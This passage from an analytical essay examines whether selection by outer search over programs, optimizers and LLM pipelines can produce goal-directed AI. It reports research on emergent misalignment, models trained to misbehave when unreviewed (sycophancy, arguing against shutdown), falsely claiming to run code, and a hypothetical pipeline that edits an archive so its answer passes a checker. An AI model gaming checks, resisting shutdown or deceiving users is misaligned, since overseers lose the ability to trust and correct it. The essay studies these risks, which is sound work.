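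In a less restricted experiment, the search started with empty programs, had up to 58 operations available for each part, and had to find programs that could tell pairs of image classes apart. It used 10,000 parallel processes. If it ran for the usual five days at the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, it would have tested between 9 and 43 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the result beat a two-layer neural network on new pairs of classes. After further tuning of its constants, the best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the original images, compared with 82.2% for the neural network. It normalised its gradients and added up its weights from every training step, both of which resemble techniques humans had invented.

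Humans could not immediately read these programs, so Real and colleagues had to remove redundant instructions, then delete or transplant sections of code to find out what each section did. They also repaired some programs by hand. For example, a program might use the square of a vector as its learning rate because the value happened to suit the training tasks. By Byrnes's test, the search did part of the design work, though on a very small scale.

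The invoice company's prompt search scores 1,000 variants, around ten billion times fewer. Scoring each variant takes 400 runs of a pipeline that contains a large language model. If a run took one second, scoring ten trillion variants would take about 127 million years of machine time. Byrnes's claim that outer loops are slow is therefore right for pipelines, but not for tiny programs that a computer can test in a fraction of a millisecond.

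Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, built neural network controllers by giving every connection in a network the same weight and searching only for the wiring. A mutation could add a node, add a connection or change the function a node computes. They tested each network with six values of the shared weight and favoured networks that did well on average and had few connections.

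For a simulated two-legged walker, the search scored about a million networks (480 in each of 2,048 generations). The table shows average rewards for the winning network and for a standard network designed by humans.

| How the weights were set | Searched wiring | Human-designed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A different random weight for each connection | −46 | −129 |
| One random weight for all connections | 51 | −107 |
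| One tuned weight for all connections | 261 | −35 |
| Every weight trained separately | 332 | 347 |

Picking the best of a million unrelated networks would exert about 20 bits of selection. The winning network has 210 connections, and specifying 210 of the possible connections among, say, 100 nodes takes about 1,250 bits. Many other wirings would presumably work as well, but the search could clearly go far beyond 20 bits by building on earlier winners.

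These networks pursue a goal the way a thermostat does. In a related task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. One group of connections pushes the cart back towards the centre of the track, and another reacts to the speed of the pole. The conflict between them swings the pole up. The network doesn't predict what will happen or compare possible moves. This fits the objection that good control often doesn't need an inner search.

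Gaier and Ha's account also shows how much a human choice can matter. They first tried giving each connection a different random weight, and the search failed. At one point the walkers seemed to be walking, but only because a bug had given every connection the same weight. This led them to use a shared weight, which made the problem easy enough for the search to solve.

### Learned optimizers and evolved rewards

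In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used a small neural network in place of the usual formula for updating weights. At each step, this learned optimizer computes the change to each weight of the model in training from the gradient, recent averages of the gradient and other information. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer so that models trained with it do well on validation data.

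In principle, Metz and colleagues could have calculated gradients for the outer loop too, by tracing the final loss back through every step of training. They found that this took a lot of computation, and that small changes to the optimizer could change the result abruptly. Earlier projects that used such gradients had been limited to short training runs, such as 20 steps. Metz and colleagues instead used an evolution strategy, which scores random variants of the optimizer and uses the scores to estimate the direction in which to change it. This let them begin with runs of 240 to 360 steps.

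The outer loop trained the optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, using 1,024 parallel workers. If every worker tested one pair of variants in each of 10,000 rounds, this would take about 20 million training runs. The finished optimizer did better on average than Adam, the standard algorithm, even when Adam used the best of 14 learning rates for each task. But it did not clearly beat standard methods tuned over a thousand or more settings per task. Training on more tasks made it much better on new ones, which again suggests that task diversity favours general procedures.

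The learned optimizer also behaved in ways nobody had specified. On a test problem with many equally good solutions, it moved towards the one with the smallest weights, while Adam moved towards the nearest one. The researchers discovered this only by running experiments on the finished optimizer. However, they had designed its architecture and given it the gradient, so the search was improving a basic method that humans had supplied. VeLO, a later learned optimizer from Google, used the same general approach with about 4,000 chip-months of computation.

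An outer search can also set the goals of agents that gradient training builds. In a 2019 paper, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play a version of Capture the Flag. Reinforcement learning trained each agent on its own internal rewards for game events, such as picking up a flag. An outer evolutionary loop copied and mutated the rewards and hyperparameters of agents that won more often.

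In that system, gradient training built the agents' skills, and the outer loop affected what they learned to pursue. Choosing one of eight reward levels for each of ten events would take only 30 bits, but those bits might determine whether a skilled agent protects its teammates or ignores them. Byrnes would classify this as tuning a human-designed algorithm. I think that's correct, but tuning a reward affects an agent's goals more than tuning most other settings does.

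In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh and colleagues used meta-gradients to train a reinforcement-learning rule that beat human-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games. The rule is a neural network that tells agents what to predict and how to update themselves. The outer loop traced the agents' later performance back through their learning to calculate how to change each of the network's weights, whereas a score-only search would receive one number from the same run. The result therefore shows that automated methods can design learning rules, but it isn't evidence about how much outer search can do.

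The table compares these projects by what the outer loop received and what it could change.

| Project | Feedback to the outer loop | What the outer loop could set | What humans supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | Scores | Instructions, memory addresses and constants | The training loop, the operations and the tasks |
| Gaier and Ha | Scores | Nodes, connections and node functions | The simulator, the reward and the shared weight |
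| Metz and colleagues | Scores, averaged into an estimated gradient | The weights of a small neural network | Gradients as input, the architecture and the tasks |
| Capture the Flag | Results of games | Internal rewards and hyperparameters | The learning algorithm and the list of events |
| Oh and colleagues | Meta-gradients | The weights of a neural network | The agents' architecture and the games |

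Only the first three projects searched for new machinery without meta-gradients, and none of them produced a system that plans. The tasks may partly explain this, since fitting data and balancing a pole do not require looking ahead.

### What evolution needed to build agents

Natural selection is an outer search that produced goal-directed agents. It uses no gradients, only differences in how many offspring organisms leave. Because no human engineers were involved, it is the best evidence that search using only scores can build planners from scratch.

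The genome stores little compared with a brain. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, or about 750 megabytes in total. Byrnes contrasts this with the more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex. Synapses and stored bits aren't directly comparable, but he concludes that humans must learn almost everything they know during their lives. This is the clearest example of the information funnel, because the genome has room for a way of learning but not for everything a person learns.

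Evolution also gains information slowly. Suppose each pair of animals has eight offspring and two survive to breed. If genes alone decided which two, selection would supply two bits per generation, the same as picking the best of four variants. Luck decides many deaths, so the real figure would be lower. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that the typical rate was about 0.29 bits per generation, and that higher animals had accumulated roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. Other models allow faster gains, because sexual reproduction lets selection act on many genes at once.

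If Kimura's estimate is about right, the total information would fit into a language model with about 28 million weights, at Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight. Nobody knows how much of it specifies the machinery for planning rather than muscles or digestion. Evolution's advantage over a developer's sweep therefore came from repeating weak selection hundreds of millions of times, with each generation starting from the survivors of the last, rather than from strong selection in any one round.

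*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, compares the speed of evolution with that of learning within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Pope thinks each brain update probably also accumulates more information than an evolutionary step. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans can pass some of theirs on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

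Pope argues that AI developers have no reason to copy this arrangement. It would mean training a model from scratch for billions of steps, making one small change to the outer algorithm and deleting the model. Developers get better results by using most of their computing power for one large training run and choosing its settings with smaller models. Pope doubts that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used as much computation as its final training run. If that is typical, developers searching for new learning algorithms at full scale would get very few attempts, as Byrnes claims.

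Neither argument rules out searches whose inner process takes very little compute, such as the search that rediscovered backpropagation. Real and colleagues could test thousands of programs per second because each program learned very little. A planner that has to learn about a complicated world before its planning becomes useful would take much longer to score. In a pipeline, however, the language model has already learned about the world before the outer search begins, so each variant can use that knowledge without repeating the training.

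## Can a little selection bring out goal-directed behaviour that a model already has?

A search over pipelines starts with a language model that can already write plans, criticise drafts and follow instructions. Suppose the invoice company would do best with a pipeline that plans its lookups, carries them out, checks the figures and tries again when they don't match. Specifying that procedure from scratch, in 300 tokens of code from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 5,000 bits. But if developers have already built 1,000 ways of connecting the components, and one of them is "plan, act, check, retry", picking it takes only about 10 bits.

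### Counting only the missing bits

The conditional description length of a behaviour is the number of bits it takes to specify that behaviour given the parts at hand. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a version of it for language models:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the weights θ

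Suppose the shortest program that can call the model and achieves a given result is b bits long. Coin flips would produce that program with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so an equally good result counts as at most b bits of selection, measured relative to random programs that can call the model.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly compressed prompts.

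Further training can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to specify a behaviour. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers had trained the same model to follow instructions and reason, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further benefit. That training included GSM8K problems, which may explain part of the reduction. Still, the result suggests that an outer search can bring out a behaviour more easily in today's heavily trained components than in the pretrained models they are built from.

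These lengths are only upper bounds, since nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. They also don't count the work of finding the program. A company can find a ten-bit choice by trying all 1,024 options, but it could never find a particular 200-bit string that way.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give a striking example of a short description. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and changed each weight matrix W by the formula

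W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the original matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. In the smallest headline run, the whole model had 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits) at 16 bits each.

The table compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions. The bit counts are the number of trained values multiplied by 16.

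| Trained numbers | Bits | GSM8K after reinforcement learning | GSM8K after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 84% |

The 15-point gain may overstate how much the model learned. In a second set of results, which takes its baselines from other researchers, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after 13 numbers are trained on harder problems, a gain of only 3.6 points. Different prompts or answer formats could explain why the two starting scores differ, in which case part of the larger gain came from learning how to present answers. The results on harder tests are more impressive, and training 13 numbers raised the average across all six benchmarks in that set from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight.

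Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates for each number of trained values and kept the best, which adds 2.8 bits of outer search. If all seven settings were equally good, picking the best would raise the score by about 1.35 standard errors through luck. That is around one point on a test of more than a thousand problems, so luck can't explain most of the gain.

Morris and colleagues raise a more serious concern, which is that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style, for instance by making the model write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics.

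*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across several model families and kinds of task. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

An outer search could in principle supply 208 bits, which is far below the 8,647-bit ceiling on the invoice company's prompt search. Training a single number still raised accuracy by about four points, and at that size there is almost no difference between outer search and gradient training. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, and if accuracy changes smoothly between them, a sweep of a hundred values could probably find a good one without gradients.

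### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model within tens of steps, even though a reward carries only about one bit per episode and pretraining provides a loss on every token. One explanation is that all the information in a reward for a correct answer concerns the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, is irrelevant to whether a calculation is correct.

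Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training makes a model learn every detail of a worked solution, because nothing marks which details matter. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens the features that go with success over many attempts, while irrelevant variation cancels out. This explanation is speculative, though it fits the comparison in the table.

By the same reasoning, a few well-aimed bits help only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, so that some attempts succeed and a small change can make them common. They couldn't teach a language to a model that outputs random tokens, because it would almost never earn a reward and would have far too much to learn from the few it got. Developers therefore often train a language model on examples of agent-like work before they start reinforcement learning.

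A validation metric is similarly targeted. Each score in the invoice company's search provides only a few bits of information, but that information is about the job the company wants done.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish eliciting what a model can already do from teaching it something new. They measure the area between the loss curve and its final level over the first pass through the data. This is similar to the loss-curve estimate of what a model absorbs in training, except that they take the final level from new examples.

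Suppose two models start with a loss of one bit on each yes-or-no question and end at 0.1 bits. The first gets there after one example, so its excess description length is 0.9 bits. The second improves steadily over 2,000 examples, so its excess is about 900 bits. The first model probably had the ability already and only needed to learn which task it was doing. In experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, sometimes a few bits in a single example.

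### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a model?

If reinforcement learning needs so few bits, it may only make a model's existing good answers more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

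The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have produced some of these successes, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The original model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

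Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied made models more reliable but gave them no new reasoning abilities, and even narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond the original model's if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum.

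Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to have an ability already. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Eight bits of selection would make an answer that appears once in 256 attempts routine, but an answer that appears once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts is practically absent. Between those extremes, a curriculum could plausibly work like the lock with partial credit, because success on easier problems makes success on harder ones less rare.

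When a search doesn't change the weights, the sharpening view is the safer assumption about any single answer from the model, but it is less informative about a pipeline that uses many answers. If the invoice model solves a difficult query in 2% of attempts and the checker reliably recognises a correct answer, a pipeline allowed 200 attempts will solve the query 98% of the time. A search could therefore make the pipeline solve such queries routinely just by choosing a higher retry limit.

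### From skills to dispositions

The worry about outer search is about what a system tries to do, rather than skills such as solving word problems. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

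Very small adapters can produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated an experiment by Turner and colleagues with a single rank-1 adapter. They trained it on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose sharply. That model represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so a rank-1 adapter on a 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrix would have 10,240 trainable values, or about 164,000 bits at 16 bits each. That is nearly 800 times as many values as in the 13-number update, but less than a millionth of the number in the model.

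Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice draws on something the model already contains. Nadaf gave the same model identical responses to read under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The model's internal activity differed between the two prompts mostly along a few directions, which were similar for four unrelated subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice led to 27.7% misaligned answers. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

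Nadaf used only one model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show where the structure came from. Blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. But other work supports the same conclusion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

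The general change may also be easier to learn than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a generally misaligned model achieved lower loss and was more stable than one that gave bad advice only on the training topic. A reader commenting on the related post *Narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* suggested that this is because a change of personality applies everywhere, whereas a conditional policy also has to specify when it applies. Specifying the condition makes the policy's description longer.

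All of these rates call for caution. Rao and colleagues first found that a misaligned model recovered after only 40 examples of good advice, but most of this effect disappeared once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports misaligned answers in 5.88% of coherent responses after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment on misaligned code. Rates also depend on the cut-offs for counting an answer as misaligned or coherent, although in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) changing the cut-offs hardly affected the ranking of models.

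These experiments show that a broad disposition can have a short description, but the disposition need not be goal-directed. A model could recommend crimes in reply to eight questions without comparing actions by how well they serve an objective. The experiments also used gradient training on examples of the bad behaviour to find the adapters. An outer search would move towards such a disposition only if the disposition raised the validation metric or happened to accompany something that did.

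An experiment with prompt search gives more direct evidence that outer search can bring out an unwanted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search over prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it couldn't run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. It targeted all three behaviours, whereas a company's search would target accuracy, but it succeeded only with the one that the model seems to have been prone to already.

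### Choosing how persistent a pipeline is

Choosing among agent wirings could affect goal-directed behaviour more directly than choosing among answers. Suppose the invoice company's menu of 1,000 wirings includes a single draft, five drafts with a vote, and a planning loop with various retry limits. If the checker is reliable and the metric ignores cost, wirings that make more attempts will tend to score higher, so the search will tend to select a more persistent pipeline even though the metric doesn't include persistence.

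This choice avoids most of the optimization power that Hubinger and colleagues call f(x), because the language model already supplies the planning and the developers supply the loop, so ten bits of selection are enough to connect the two. As with the option that picks the best of five drafts, the result can have goal-directed structure even though its objective covers only one query.

The way a pipeline is wired can also make an objective last longer. If the pipeline writes unfinished tasks to a file and reads the file each morning, it can keep working on a task for weeks, even though the language model retains nothing between calls. Adding the file might take one bit of selection. A search would keep the file if it raised the validation metric by helping the pipeline finish long queries.

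This step of the argument lacks direct evidence on whether selection on a metric makes real systems more persistent. The results from prompt and code searches such as GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are task scores, which can rise for other reasons, such as better instructions, fewer formatting errors or more attempts.

To test whether a little selection brings out goal-directed behaviour that a model already has, researchers could take one language model and one set of wirings, then choose some systems at random and others by their score on a metric. They would give every system the same tasks with an added obstacle, such as a missing document, an instruction to stop or a forbidden shortcut that raises the score. They would then measure how long each system continued and how often it took the shortcut. Comparing the best of 8, 128 and 1,024 wirings would show whether the effect grows as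 selection increases from three to seven to ten bits. Fixing the number of model calls would distinguish a stronger tendency to pursue the metric from the effect of having more attempts.

### Could tests of the components catch it?

One reply to this worry is that a search can only elicit what the language model already does under some prompt. If so, developers can test the model before they build a pipeline around it, and that test would cover every pipeline configuration the search could choose, including those it hasn't tried yet.

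Kane and colleagues trained five copies of an eight-billion-parameter model to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. The hidden behaviours included sycophancy and arguing against being shut down. The researchers couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls with ten kinds of prompting attack. They then trained a random 5% of the trainable parameters on examples that openly showed each behaviour. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it generally, and did so faster than the controls in all five cases.

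The same method produced results that agreed with those of Chowdhury and colleagues' prompt search. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, pretending to run code reached 64% of its level when they trained the whole adapter. Lashing out and recommending drugs stayed at zero. But the method requires examples of the behaviour, so testers have to think of the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

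In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested how well various techniques recover abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden. Many techniques worked on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. On open-ended programming problems, only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded with models protected by a method called circuit breaking. Finding nothing by prompting a component is therefore weak evidence that a search won't find anything. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also distinguishes prompting a model, with or without extra software around it, from fine-tuning it for a specific dangerous task.

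The counterargument is that a combined system may pursue aims that none of its components shows alone. For example, neither the language model nor the file of unfinished tasks has a lasting objective, but the loop that joins them does. Testing the model by itself could establish that it writes good plans and follows them, but not what happens when it receives the same unfinished plan every morning.

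A composite can also amplify something a component does only rarely. Suppose the checker compares a draft with the archived documents, and the pipeline has permission to edit the archive. When the figures don't match, the language model proposes changing the document in one attempt out of 200. A test of 100 attempts would miss this behaviour 61% of the time. If a document is wrong, no honest answer can pass the check, so the retry loop selects the edit, the one action that does pass. A pipeline that retries up to 200 times has a 63% chance of making that edit.

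Component tests would still help in this example. A longer test would reveal the 1-in-200 behaviour, and developers who knew about it could work out what 200 retries would do or remove the permission to edit. An aim that depends on several components exchanging notes over many days would be harder to foresee, so developers would also have to test the finished pipeline. The invoice company's validation metric can't replace that test. The accountant wrote a correct answer to each of its 400 questions, so a pipeline that edits the archive only when no honest answer can pass might never do so during the search.
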